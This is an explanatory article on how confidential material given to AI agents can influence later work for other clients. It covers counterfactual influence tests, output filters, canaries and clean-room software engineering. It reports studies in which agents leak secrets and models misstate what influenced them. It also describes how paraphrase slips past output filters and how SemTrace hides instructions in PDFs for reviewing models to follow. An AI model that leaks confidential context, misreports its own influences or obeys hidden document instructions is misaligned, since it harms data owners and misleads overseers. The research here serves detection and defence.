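# Keeping confidential context out of AI agent outputs: clean rooms, trade secret cases and information-flow control

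## What it means for an agent's output to derive from a secret

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, which let it carry out a task in steps. Companies give agents confidential documents, and the same agent may later work for someone who has no right to those documents. Keeping the secret out of that later work is harder than stopping the agent from quoting it. An agent can use what it has read without copying a line, just as an engineer who has read a competitor's test results can use them to design a better product.

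Three older fields deal with versions of this problem. Clean-room software engineering separates the people who have seen the original program from the people who write the new one. In trade secret litigation, a court decides after a product exists whether its maker used someone else's secret to build it. Information-flow control labels data and uses software to restrict where anything computed from that data may go.

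### What the agent has in front of it

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is a position paper by security researchers at Google, other companies and several universities. It describes an agent as a model that processes a user's task together with outside information, then requests actions through tools, such as opening a file, running a command or contacting a server. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) explains that the model chooses when to query a document store, what to query for and how to act on the result. This normally happens in a loop, where each result comes back as more text and the model then picks its next step.

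A model's context is everything it receives when it produces an output. This includes instructions and messages, and *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) also lists retrieved documents, persistent memory and tool outputs.

A secret can get into the context without anyone deciding to put it there. Users sometimes upload the file themselves, but retrieval software also searches a document store and pastes in whatever passages match the task. An agent that opens a mailbox to find a delivery date also gets the rest of the thread. Memory is the least visible route. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a help page for its Claude assistant, describes a feature that saves notes by topic during a chat and carries them into later chats and tasks. Each project has its own memory space, and on business plans the feature is off by default. If a user deletes a conversation,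 the memory entries that came from it remain until someone deletes them too. Badly designed memory can also expose one user's information to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment with synthetic users in which a search over one pooled store returned another user's entries. Separating the stores, or checking who owned each entry, prevented this.

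Once the material is in the context, the model processes it all as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats separating information from different sources within that stream as an open research challenge. A sandbox can control whether the agent may open a file, but not what the agent does with the contents afterwards.

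### An invented example: 43°C

In an example with invented companies and figures, an engineering firm runs one agent for all its projects. Client A gives the firm confidential notes from tests in which A's engineers found that a charger should cut back the current once the battery reaches 43°C. The agent reads the notes. Some weeks later, the firm asks the agent for a charging design for client B, and the design cuts back the current at 43°C.

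The two texts have no sentences in common. A competent engineer might have arrived at the same figure from a public datasheet for similar batteries. Nobody told the agent to use A's notes, and B's design doesn't show whether it did.

### Access, resemblance and influence

Arguments about a case like this tend to confuse three questions: whether the agent had access to the secret, whether the output resembles it, and whether the secret influenced the output. Logs can often show whether the agent had access, and anyone with both texts can judge the resemblance. Influence is what A cares about, but neither the logs nor the texts show it directly.

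Copyright law infers influence from access and similarity. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025), a mathematical treatment of copying by generative models, summarises the American rule that a plaintiff must prove both that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the original and that the two works are substantially similar. Creating a similar work independently is lawful. The inference is fairly safe for novels, because two people rarely write the same chapter by chance. It is much weaker for a temperature threshold, because if sensible values lie between 40 and 50 degrees, designers working independently will often choose the same one.

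*Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (Lorup, 2026) shows that resemblance can be badly misleading even in a controlled experiment. A small model played two roles, a proposer and a verifier, each with private notes. In one version, a mask stopped the verifier from reading the proposer's notes. Counting shared four-token sequences still gave an apparent leakage rate of 84%, because both roles were solving the same problem and wrote down the same equations. Lorup also planted odd strings in the private notes and looked for them in the verifier's text. This second test found no leakage even without the mask, when the verifier could read the strings but repeated none of them.

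An intervention did separate the two versions. Lorup swapped one role's notes for notes from another problem, kept the rest of the text the same, and checked whether the other role's text became less likely. The mask reduced how often this happened overall, from 54.4% of trials to 13.6%. With the mask on, swapping the proposer's notes still affected the verifier's text in 25.3% of trials, while swapping the verifier's notes affected the proposer's text in only 2.0%. The remaining influence came through the proposer's public statement rather than through a hole in the mask, because the model's internal representation of that statement still carried traces of the proposer's private notes. When Lorup blocked this path in a larger follow-up, the effect disappeared in all 13,734 comparisons.

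So a secret can have an indirect influence. Roughly the same thing would happen at the engineering firm if the agent saved a harmless-looking "lessons learned" note after reading A's tests and reopened it while working for B. The logs for B's project would show no access to A's file.

### A counterfactual definition

The logic of the swap also gives a workable definition of derivation. An output derives from a secret if removing the secret, and changing nothing else, would have changed the output or its probability.

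The definition has to mention probability because language models usually choose their words by sampling. The same agent on the same task may write 43 on Monday and 45 on Tuesday, so one run with the notes and one run without them settle very little. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, turned the idea into a measurement. For an output y and a piece s of the context, in simplified form:

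influence of s on y = | log p(y, given the full context) − log p(y, given the context without s) |

They calculate this for each token and add up the results. Suppose the firm's agent writes 43 with a probability of 60% when A's notes are in the context and 20% when they are not. The score is the natural logarithm of 60/20, about 1.1. If the probabilities were 60% and 58%, the score would be about 0.03, and the notes would hardly have mattered, even though the design contains A's exact number. The calculation requires the model's full output probabilities, which the providers of closed models generally restrict.

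Flemings and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for John Doe's address, a document in the context contains it, and the model supplies it. If the model still gives the address after someone removes it from the document, the model must have learned it from its training data (which can itself be a form of exposure to a secret), even though anyone comparing the original output with the document would call it a leak. The same doubt arises in the 43°C case because of the datasheet.

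The definition fails in cases of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose the agent has both A's notes and the datasheet in its context, and either would have been enough to produce 43. If only one of them is removed, the agent still writes 43, so by this test neither document influenced the output. That cannot be right if the agent would have chosen another figure with both removed. The result favors the firm, and A has good reason to object to it.

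Cohen reports a similar objection from copyright scholars. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann criticized an earlier counterfactual definition of copying because a defendant who copied from the plaintiff does not escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. The parallel is imperfect, since a public datasheet is a lawful source and not another copy of A's notes. Still, a counterfactual test shows whether the secret changed the result, but not which document the agent drew on.

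### Using a secret without disclosing it

Much of the research on agents and privacy measures disclosure, where private information reaches someone who should not have it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but is not yet authorised to see them. The agent may well put Priya's figures in its reply to Marco. Agents are still bad at avoiding such disclosures. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 936 workplace tasks and found leakage rates between 32.5% and 94.4% in single runs.

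An agent could score perfectly on such a test and still derive its work from a secret. In the 43°C case, B receives a number with nothing to mark it as A's, and an output filter that looks for passages from the notes would probably let the design through. The secret could also influence the work without A's number appearing in the text.

Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave models 24 everyday organisational decisions between a more cautious and a less cautious option, with and without an extra passage about past failures or successes that left the facts of the task unchanged. Accounts of failure cut the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option from about 50% to under 1%. Claude Opus 4.7's rate moved by roughly 40 percentage points in either direction. Telling the open-weight models to assess the material critically reduced the effect of the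 failure stories by about 37% but did not reduce that of the success stories. Similarly, an agent that has read about A's overheating batteries might give B a slower charge or an extra sensor that A's notes never mention.

An irrelevant number in a model's context can also shift its answers. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) placed a sentence about a slot machine that contained such a number before factual questions. The answers of all four small open models they tested shifted towards the number, in the strongest case by about a fifth of the range of possible answers. If something similar happened at the firm, A's 43 could turn what would have been a 46 in B's design into a 44. The 44 would then derive from the notes, even though comparing the texts would find no match.

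A secret can also affect an agent's output by making the agent avoid it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to keep a number confidential and then gave them ordinary, unrelated requests. The models refused every direct attempt to extract the number, yet a decoder that the researchers had trained on each model's outputs recovered two-digit secrets perfectly from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is probably because a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, and the decoder can detect the omission. These are best-case results for the attacker, since requests for lists of numbers revealed the most and open-ended requests revealed almost nothing. Still, if the firm's agent avoids 43 and writes 45 because 43 is A's confidential figure, then the 45 also derives from A's notes.

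In the experiment closest to the firm's situation, Gupta, Krier and Matlin (*When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, 2026) had one small open model serve two clients with opposing aims, such as ready cash and long-term growth, in a shared conversation. They counted only decisions in which the model followed the client's aim when that client was alone in the context. With both clients present, the model departed from the current client's aim in 22% of 150 such decisions and followed the other client's outright in 11.3%. An engineering firm would presumably use a much stronger model, but the results of Zheng and colleagues on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 give little reason to assume that a stronger model alone would solve the problem.

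An agent's assurance that it ignored A's notes is rather weak evidence, because models can be wrong about what affected their output. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted single words from a model's reasoning and picked out those whose removal changed the next word the model predicted. They then asked the same model whether deleting the word would make a difference. Depending on the model and the test, it wrongly answered no in 10.7% to 79.7% of cases. The study used small open models and single words, often trivial ones, so we can infer little from these rates about whole documents.

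### What A, B and the firm would want proved

Client A wants to prove that the agent used its notes. It can probably show that the agent had access to them, and it can point to the matching figure of 43. But the agent could easily have arrived at 43 without the notes, so A also needs evidence that the design would have been different without them, or a match on something harder to guess, such as an odd exception for nearly empty batteries that appears in no datasheet. Before any dispute, A would prefer a guarantee that its notes cannot affect work for other clients at all.

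Client B never saw the notes. It wants to be able to sell the design without facing a claim from A, so it would like a source for every figure, such as a page of the datasheet, a calculation or one of B's own tests. B also paid for a design that suits its own batteries, and 43°C may be right for A's batteries but wrong for B's.

The firm has the hardest job because it has to prove non-derivation, meaning the absence of any influence, to both of them. The simplest proof would be that the agent had no access to A's notes while it worked for B, whether in its context, its memory or a summary it had written earlier. In the example, the firm cannot show this, so it has to argue that the notes did not influence the output. Its best evidence is the datasheet, which shows that the agent could have arrived at 43°C without A's notes. A will answer that the agent did not have to work without them.

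## Why checking the output is not enough

The firm has both A's notes and B's design, so it can start by comparing them. Many companies already run output filters, which are programs that inspect outgoing text and block or edit whatever looks confidential. These range from a list of forbidden words to a second language model that checks the output for confidential material.

Suppose the agent did use A's notes. It might have reworded A's rule as "Above 43°C, the charger steps down to half power", or written 44°C instead of 46°C because it had seen A's figure of 43°C. It might have left out a fast-charging mode it would otherwise have offered, or picked the more expensive of two temperature sensors because the cheaper one did badly in A's tests. A reliable check would have to flag all of these designs but pass one in which the agent took 43°C from the datasheet instead.

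### Forbidden strings and patterns

The simplest filter checks the output against a list of strings or patterns and reports any match. The patterns are usually regular expressions, which describe the form of a string, such as 12 to 19 digits for a card number. *PRISM* (2026), a detector for secrets that leak between agents, has such rules for email addresses, access keys and runs of eight or more digits.

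Such rules catch secrets with a distinctive format, which a two-digit temperature doesn't have. The firm could add "43" to the list, but the filter would then block any document with a page 43, along with the innocent design. It would still miss 109.4°F, the same temperature, and find no match in the 44, the missing mode or the more expensive sensor.

Output checks can miss even verbatim copies. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's client alert *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* cites a former Google engineer, since convicted, who pasted source code into PDF files that Google's loss-prevention systems missed.

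### Shared wording

A more flexible check measures how much wording two texts share. It splits the output into n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words or tokens, and counts how many also occur in the secret. *PRISM* uses sequences of three:

overlap = (three-token sequences in the output that also occur in the secret) / (all three-token sequences in the output)

A variant called fingerprinting stores short numerical codes computed from the sequences, so the scanner doesn't need a readable copy of the secret.

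Suppose A's notes contain the sentence "Cut the charging current when the cell temperature reaches 43°C". The reworded rule shares no three-word sequence with it and scores 0. Now suppose an agent that never saw the notes works from a datasheet and writes "Reduce the charging current when the cell temperature reaches 45°C". Six of its eight three-word sequences match, so it scores 75%. The filter flags this independent design, which doesn't contain A's 43°C threshold, and passes the one derived from A's notes.

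*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) also uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of symbols that two texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is the length of that series divided by the length of the shorter text. It can still detect a copied passage after small edits, but not after a full rewrite. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy in language models, warns that measures of token overlap often miss abstracted summaries. A low score is therefore weak evidence that one text was not derived from another. This matters for the AI-written version of chardet, a Python library, because its maintainer relied on a low score.

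### Similar meaning

Embedding models cope better with paraphrase. They turn a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual score for an output o and a secret s is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity = e(o) · e(s) / (‖e(o)‖ ‖e(s)‖)

A score near 1 means the texts are very similar. Cai and colleagues also compare the output with the source in chunks of a few sentences, because one relevant paragraph has little effect on the vector of a long document.

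The reworded rule would probably now score high, but so would nearly any competent charger design, including the innocent one, because they all describe reducing the current as a battery heats up. Changing 43 to 46 would barely affect the score. A threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would probably also flag most of the firm's own charger work.

Entailment models, which estimate whether one sentence follows from another, should distinguish numbers more precisely. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Embedding Transmission for End-Cloud Collaboration* (2025) measures leakage by running such a model in both directions, because two sentences can share most of their words and still mean different things. This check should clear the independent design with 45, but it would also clear the derived design with 44 and flag the 43 that came from the datasheet.

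These scores cannot detect a source's influence on the missing fast-charging mode or the choice of sensor. Cai and colleagues call this implicit control influence, where a source changes what the agent does but none of its content appears in the result. For these cases, they ask a model whether the agent would have taken the same action without the source, instead of comparing texts. With that step included, their system found 93.5% of the information flows in their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. However, it needs the full log of the agent's steps, and it relies on the model's prediction instead of rerunning the agent without the source.

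### A second model as judge

A model judge receives the output and the confidential items, often with a note on who may know what, and decides whether the output discloses any of them. It can recognise a paraphrase, convert a temperature from Fahrenheit and understand a hint. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that their judge agreed with human labels 83% to 91% of the time. Some labelling systems use a similar judgement to decide what they may release.

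Language models used as judges can be erratic, though. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on the outputs of six models whose prompts contained fake names, card numbers and other personal data. On average, pattern rules found 41% of the leaks, a small model trained to recognise names and similar items found 56%, and a Claude Opus judge found 85%. The Opus judge's score, weighted by the seriousness of each leak, was above 0.99 on outputs from Llama and Mixtral but only 0.26 on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. All of these leaks were verbatim, which is the easiest kind to find.

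In the 43°C case, a better judge would hardly help. The agent could write the same design, word for word, from either A's notes or the datasheet. A judge that sees only the design and the notes would get identical inputs in both cases, so it would have no basis for telling them apart. It would either flag the agent that used the datasheet or clear the one that used the notes. Giving the judge the datasheet as well would show that an innocent source existed, but not that the agent used it.

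Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 routine tasks with a random selection of facts about a user in its context, then tried to tell from the output whether a given fact had been there. A judge looking for explicit mentions spotted 8.2% of the facts that were present and wrongly reported 2.4% of those that were not. A classifier trained on Opus's own outputs spotted 63.8%, so the facts had often affected the text in ways the judge missed. But the classifier also wrongly reported about 32% of the absent facts, which makes it far too unreliable to settle a dispute over one design.

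An agent can even disclose a secret by omitting something or leaving it unchanged, as Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) found in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. A judge that reads only what the agent wrote has nothing to flag.

### What filters do well

The firm should still run filters, because they take little compute and agents do repeat secrets word for word. In the workplace tests by Guo and colleagues, agents leaked credit-card information 17.1% of the time on average and US social security numbers 29.4% of the time. A pattern rule can catch many such strings in a fraction of a second, and anyone can read the rule to see why it fired. The name recogniser in the comparison by Ahrend and colleagues has only 205 million parameters, which is small enough to run on every output, and it was better than the Opus judge at catching the most serious items. If a filter finds a long passage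 of A's notes in B's design, that is also good evidence of copying.

Editing the text to remove a secret is less reliable. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested 20 prompts that identified a person or organisation through context, such as an executive whose spouse works for a competitor. A small judge model could identify the target in 95% of them, both before and after software removed names and patterns. When another model rephrased the prompts, the judge could identify the target in 100%. Similarly, deleting A's name from a design would leave A's threshold in place.

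### How often agents disclose what they were given

Most benchmarks in this area are based on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether the flow of information follows the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a doctor but not to a landlord. Researchers typically give an agent a task, place confidential material alongside the material it needs so that it will find both, and have a model check what it sends.

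Fu and colleagues built 125 office tasks, usually with four items that the recipient needed and four that they should not see. The share of tasks in which a model disclosed at least one confidential item ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, across nine models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was low partly because it said less in general, passing on only 53% of what recipients needed. An instruction to withhold sensitive information cut GPT-5's disclosure rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of needed material that it delivered also fell, from 93% to 81%.

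Newer models still leak confidential information. The lowest leak rate that Guo and colleagues found was 32.5%, for Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, and it rose to 46.0% when they counted a leak in any of five attempts. These figures overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The agents leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time, about five times as often as card information. Like a preference, a charging threshold in a page of test notes doesn't look like a secret, so I expect agents to treat it more like a preference than a card number.

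Models can leak more in longer conversations. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of open models that talked to each other, each with private facts about its own user. Extending the conversation from one turn to six raised leakage by up to three times, and the models that completed more of the task also leaked more.

Telling a model to keep a secret can make the secret easier to recover. Fairoze and colleagues, whose decoder recovered numbers from the way models avoided them, also varied the wording of the instruction. The decoder got 5.4% of the digits right, no better than guessing, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a one-line instruction, and 64.3% when it had a long, emphatic policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided its secret almost completely with every wording they tried, and this avoidance is what the decoder uses.

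### Reasoning traces

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives the firm more text to check. Models often protect confidential data less well in this reasoning than in their answers. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) told eight open models to replace personal data in their reasoning with placeholders. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in about 5% of its reasoning traces, and the others did so in roughly 1% or fewer. Real personal data appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model. When the researchers made three models reason for longer, the models' answers disclosed less personal data but their reasoning contained more.

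*Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) similarly reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answer but often did in the summary of its reasoning. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) also found sensitive conclusions that appeared in the trace but not in the final answer.

A trace in which the agent cites A's notes while working for B would be strong evidence for A. A trace that never mentions the notes is much weaker evidence for the firm, because models' accounts of what influenced them are often wrong, as Jiang and colleagues found when they deleted single words.

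### When unrelated context shifts the answer

Irrelevant words can shift a model's answer, just as irrelevant numbers can. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) named this effect semantic leakage. If told that a man likes yellow, a model may say he drives a school bus. The model might only be making a bad guess about the man, so in *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave the trait to someone other than the person the model had to describe, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is".

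For each prompt, they checked whether the answer was closer in meaning to the irrelevant word than an answer to the same prompt without that word. This would happen about half the time if the word had no effect, but it happened more often in all nine models. In four of them, the effect was stronger than when both sentences were about the same person. Eight of the nine were small open models and the other was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the effect may be weaker in current agents. Still, the setup closely resembles the firm's problem, with A's facts affecting an answer about B.

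Chen and colleagues could see the effect only by comparing answers with and without the irrelevant sentence, over 246 prompts. A single answer that gives Michael's favorite food as something with eucalyptus in it would not prove the effect, and B's design is also a single answer.

### Planted markers

A canary is a detail planted in a confidential document because it is very unlikely to appear anywhere else. Cai and colleagues append a random code to each document that an agent reads, then search the agent's later actions for it. This method produced no false alarms. Mistakes can also serve as unintended canaries. Motorola, for example, found its own coding errors in the software of its rival Hytera, despite cosmetic edits.

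Client A could write its threshold as 43.17°C, with two meaningless decimals. Suppose that 10% of designs derived from the notes would keep the decimals, and that one independent design in 10,000 would happen to contain the same figure. The evidence then changes the odds of derivation as follows:

- marker found: odds multiplied by 0.10 / 0.0001 = 1,000
- marker absent: odds multiplied by 0.90 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.9

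Finding 43.17 in B's design would almost prove that the agent used the confidential information, but its absence would be very weak evidence that the agent didn't, because it may have rounded the number.

The absence of a marker is more informative if the marker can survive rewriting. *SemTrace* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) took a set of research papers and picked 12 pairs of true but rarely mentioned facts from each. It then hid an instruction in each PDF telling any model that reviewed the paper to mention one particular fact from each pair. The detector counts the matches in a review, subtracts the mismatches and ignores unclear cases. A reviewer who chose one fact from each pair at random would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching all 12.

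Because the detector looks for facts, the signature should survive a paraphrase better than a fixed phrase would. If, for example, it survived 70% of the time and almost never arose by chance, its absence would cut the odds of exposure to about 30% of their previous value. But the method depends on a model obeying instructions hidden in a document, and developers try to stop agents from doing that because attackers hide instructions the same way. The signature also shows only that the model read the paper. Zhang and colleagues told the model not to let the planted facts affect its score or criticisms, so a review can carry the full signature whether or not the paper's confidential content influenced the rest of the review.

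## How clean-room software engineering works

A clean room controls what the writers of a new program can read, so that nobody has to guess afterwards what influenced them. Computer companies made the method famous in the 1980s by using it to sell products compatible with a competitor's without infringing the copyright in its software. It works well for that purpose. The engineering firm has a harder problem, because copyright lets anyone use an idea, and A wants to protect the idea of cutting the current at 43°C.

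### Why access matters

Plaintiffs seldom have direct evidence of copying, so US courts rely on evidence of access and similarity. A clean room keeps developers from having access to the original software. In *Software Reverse Engineering and Cleanrooming, When Is It Infringement?*, Owens (1993) says that companies use clean rooms to make copying harder to prove.

Owens describes a 1985 case, *E.F. Johnson v. Uniden*, in which the defendant had no such protection. Uniden wanted its mobile radios to work with Johnson's, so its engineers took Johnson's program apart. Johnson had no direct evidence of copying, but the court inferred it because the two programs contained the same errors and unnecessary instructions. The judge didn't object to the engineers studying the code, which both sides called standard practice. Uniden would have been safe if it had taken only the general outline and written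 the detailed code itself.

A programmer who has read the original code may copy it without realizing, so a promise not to copy isn't enough. Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old*, part of a legal treatise on software, gives the example of George Harrison, who had heard "He's So Fine" years before he wrote "My Sweet Lord". A court found that he had infringed the older song's copyright, even though he may have copied it unconsciously.

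Replacing the original code piece by piece until none is left doesn't help either. Digital Law Online compares this to translating a novel a little at a time, since the result is still a translation even though none of the original words remain. The program's structure is also likely to survive. The treatise found no case law on this but concluded that probably only something as drastic as a clean room would keep the new code from being a derivative of the original. The same reasoning is an objection to the AI-written chardet.

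### The procedure

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), by a working group of trade secret specialists at an American legal institute, includes a sample protocol. Companies vary the details, but a full version with two teams goes roughly like this:

1. The exposed team, which Sedona calls the dirty team, studies the original. Its members may read the source code, disassemble the program, test how it behaves or read the manuals, and they list everything they use.
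2. They write a specification that describes what the new program has to do.
3. A reviewer checks the specification for protected material. In a copyright clean room this is generally a lawyer. Sedona's term is a monitor, who sends the document back to the exposed team until nothing protected is left in it.
4. The clean team writes the program from the specification. The company picks people who have never seen the original, sometimes after a questionnaire about their previous jobs, and sometimes hires a new team.
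5. If the clean team has questions, it sends them in writing to the monitor, who may edit them before passing them on and checks the answers before they go back.
6. Both teams log the documents they consult and the messages they exchange. The protocol names everyone involved, with the dates they joined and left. At the end they may also sign statements that they did not use the protected material.

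If a clean programmer sees protected material, the protocol requires them to report it immediately. The company can then quarantine the document, remove the programmer or, at worst, start again with a new team.

A monitor from outside the company is more credible but may not recognise the protected information, while a company engineer would recognise it but has a reason to let a useful detail through. Either one needs to know roughly what the secret is to find it, and so becomes another person exposed to it who exchanges messages with the clean team. The Sedona Conference warns that an opponent will probably examine those messages closely, and that courts have sometimes ordered companies to hand them over even when the monitor was a lawyer.

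The exposed team can also get the company into trouble, since disassembling a program involves copying it. Accolade, a video game maker, disassembled Sega's games to learn how to make its own run on Sega's console. It wrote the requirements in a manual and then wrote new games from the manual. The trial judge ruled for Sega, and Microprocessor Report, a trade newsletter, quotes her suggestion that Accolade could have used a clean room instead. The appeals court disagreed with her in 1992 and held, as Owens explains, that disassembly is fair use if the company has a legitimate reason and no other way to get at the parts of the program that copyright doesn't protect. That ruling settles only the copyright question, and if the exposed team received the material under a confidentiality agreement, the agreement may forbid reading it for this purpose.

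### The IBM PC BIOS

The best-known clean rooms produced compatible versions of the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the computer and lets programs use the keyboard, screen and disks. A rival machine needed a BIOS that behaved the same way, or programs written for the IBM PC might not run on it. Compaq developed one for its portable computer, which it announced in 1982. Phoenix Technologies followed in 1984 and licensed its version to other manufacturers, so they could sell compatible machines without running their own clean rooms.

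IBM had printed the source code of its BIOS in a technical manual. This made the exposed team's work easier, but any experienced PC programmer might have read the code and therefore be unsuitable for the clean team.

Publication also meant that the way the BIOS worked was no secret, so the exposed team could explain every function in as much detail as the clean team needed, provided it left out IBM's code. The engineering firm can't do the same with A's notes, because an accurate description of them would reveal what A wants to protect.

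### NEC v. Intel

The most famous court case about clean rooms was over microcode, a program inside a processor that breaks each instruction into the small steps its circuits carry out. In that case, the clean-room version of the microcode came after the product. Babbage (2023), in *Intel vs NEC*, recounts that the Japanese company NEC first sold close copies of Intel's 8086 and 8088 processors. Intel sued in 1982, and in 1983 NEC agreed to pay royalties for the microcode.

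NEC then designed two faster processors, the V20 and V30, which ran the same programs. The owner of an IBM PC could replace its Intel 8088 with a V20. NEC had written new microcode for both processors, with instructions 29 bits long instead of Intel's 21, and believed it owed no royalties. Intel warned NEC's customers that they might face lawsuits, so NEC asked a federal court to declare that it had not infringed Intel's copyright.

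NEC was in a weak position because Intel could point to both access and similarity. Hiroaki Kaneko, one of the engineers behind NEC's new microcode, had earlier extracted Intel's microcode from the chip and studied it. NEC's microcode dealt with a hardware bug in the same way as Intel's and handled certain errors similarly.

By the time the first trial ended in July 1986, NEC's lawyers thought they might well lose, so they arranged for replacement microcode. One engineer studied Intel's processors and wrote a specification. Another, Gary Davidian, wrote the new microcode without seeing Intel's. According to Babbage, Davidian worked at home with the specifications for NEC's chips, a software emulator and a set of tests, and regularly sent questions to NEC in Tokyo. He had six months to do the work, with a bonus for every day he saved, and he finished in 15 days.

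Davidian's microcode resembled Intel's in several places, so NEC offered it as evidence. The first judge, William Ingram, had ruled on only some of the issues when NEC found out that he owned $80 of Intel stock through an investment club. He eventually withdrew, and his findings no longer count. His replacement, William Gray, told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that before a two-day tutorial he hadn't known "the difference between a semiconductor and third base". Gray probably found a second programmer's attempt at the same job easier to assess than hundreds of lines of microcode. But according to Tech Monitor, NEC called Davidian's code very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences.

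In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.*, Gray (1989) held that copyright protects microcode. NEC had argued that many of Intel's sequences were too short and too constrained by their function to count as original. Gray answered that such constraints affect whether a copyright was infringed, not whether it exists, and that the alleged infringer has to prove them. Davidian's work helped NEC prove them, because if a programmer who had never seen Intel's microcode wrote much the same sequence, the hardware had probably left little choice.

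Babbage reports that Gray called Davidian's microcode "compelling evidence" and found that NEC had not infringed. Gray also found that Intel had forfeited its copyright, because some licensees had sold chips without a copyright notice. NEC kept selling the V20 and V30 with its original microcode and made only a few chips with Davidian's.

The clean-room experiment tested whether a programmer could arrive at the same code without having seen Intel's. It could not show how Kaneko had written NEC's code. He may have remembered one of Intel's sequences and used it, even if he would have eventually worked out the same one himself. Gray didn't have to settle that, because copyright doesn't protect code that function dictates, wherever the programmer got it.

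The experiment also had only one subject. The match between Davidian's code and Intel's showed that an independent programmer could write that sequence, but not how often independent programmers would. It is hard to hire many programmers for such a test, but a company can repeat an agent's task many times with the secret removed.

Davidian's work was also shaped by NEC's hardware, which contained the same bug as Intel's, so any programmer writing for it would have had to deal with the bug. Some of the similarity may therefore have come from NEC's choices in designing the chip rather than from the job of running Intel's instructions. The questions to Tokyo may be another source, since a helpful answer from someone who knew Kaneko's microcode could have passed part of it to Davidian.

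AMD also had clean-room microcode to fall back on while it fought Intel over the right to use Intel's microcode. Slater reported that AMD's cheaper 486SX processors already contained the clean-room version. If AMD had lost, it would have had to withdraw its 486DX chips but could have kept selling the 486SX.

### Computer Associates v. Altai

Altai, a software company, used a clean room to replace a program that contained copied code. It had hired a programmer from its competitor Computer Associates, and he brought source code with him. About 30% of the program he wrote for Altai came from that code. Altai's management found out when Computer Associates sued. Altai then shut the programmer out of the project and had eight programmers who had not worked on the first version rewrite it.

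Altai paid damages for the first version but won on the second. In 1992, the appeals court set out a method that many other courts have used. A court breaks the older program down into levels, from its overall purpose to its individual lines, and filters out whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as elements dictated by efficiency or taken from the public domain. It then compares what is left with the new program. Digital Law Online calls Altai's procedure a "limited clean room" and notes that the appeals court spent little time on it. The treatise reads the opinion as suggesting that a program written this way does not infringe as long as function dictates the parts that are similar.

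Unlike NEC, Altai shipped the code its clean programmers had written, so the procedure was evidence of where the product came from. But Computer Associates had also sued for theft of trade secrets, and the rewrite did not settle that claim, which the appeals court sent back to the lower court. A programmer who has never seen the original code can still use a secret method that someone else has described.

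### What the specification lets through

The specification is the weak point of a clean room because it passes knowledge from people who have seen the original to people who haven't. If it is too vague, the clean team will have to ask questions, and if it is too detailed, the team may reproduce choices that the original developers spent years getting right.

Describing a program's structure is a risk even under copyright law. In 1986, a court found that the idea behind one program was the efficient running of a dental laboratory, and it treated nearly everything else in the program, including its structure, as protected expression. By that standard, a specification that lists the original's modules and the order in which they run could contain protected expression without quoting any code. Much less of a program is protected under the Altai decision, but a company still can't be sure that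 a faithful description of the structure is safe.

A reviewer is supposed to stop the original code from reaching the programmers, but Accolade's manual contained a short piece of Sega's startup code, which the console checked for before running a game. Accolade's programmers put it in every game as a standard header, so Sega's trademark appeared on the screen when a player started one. Owens reports that the appeals court allowed this because Accolade had no other known way to make its games run.

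Tests are part of the specification too. Davidian had tests that his microcode needed to pass. If the engineering firm gave a clean team tests that passed only chargers that cut the current at 43°C, the team would find the number by trial and error, even if it wasn't in the written specification.

Approval by an exposed manager can have the same effect. The Sedona Conference suggests that when a company can't do without such a person, it might limit them to giving broad guidance or to approving or rejecting the finished product. A single rejection reveals little, but if the threshold is a whole number of degrees from 40 to 50, there are only 11 possibilities, and four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. A manager who keeps sending the design back because it "doesn't feel right yet" could steer the team to A's figure without stating it.

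### Copyright and trade secrets need different specifications

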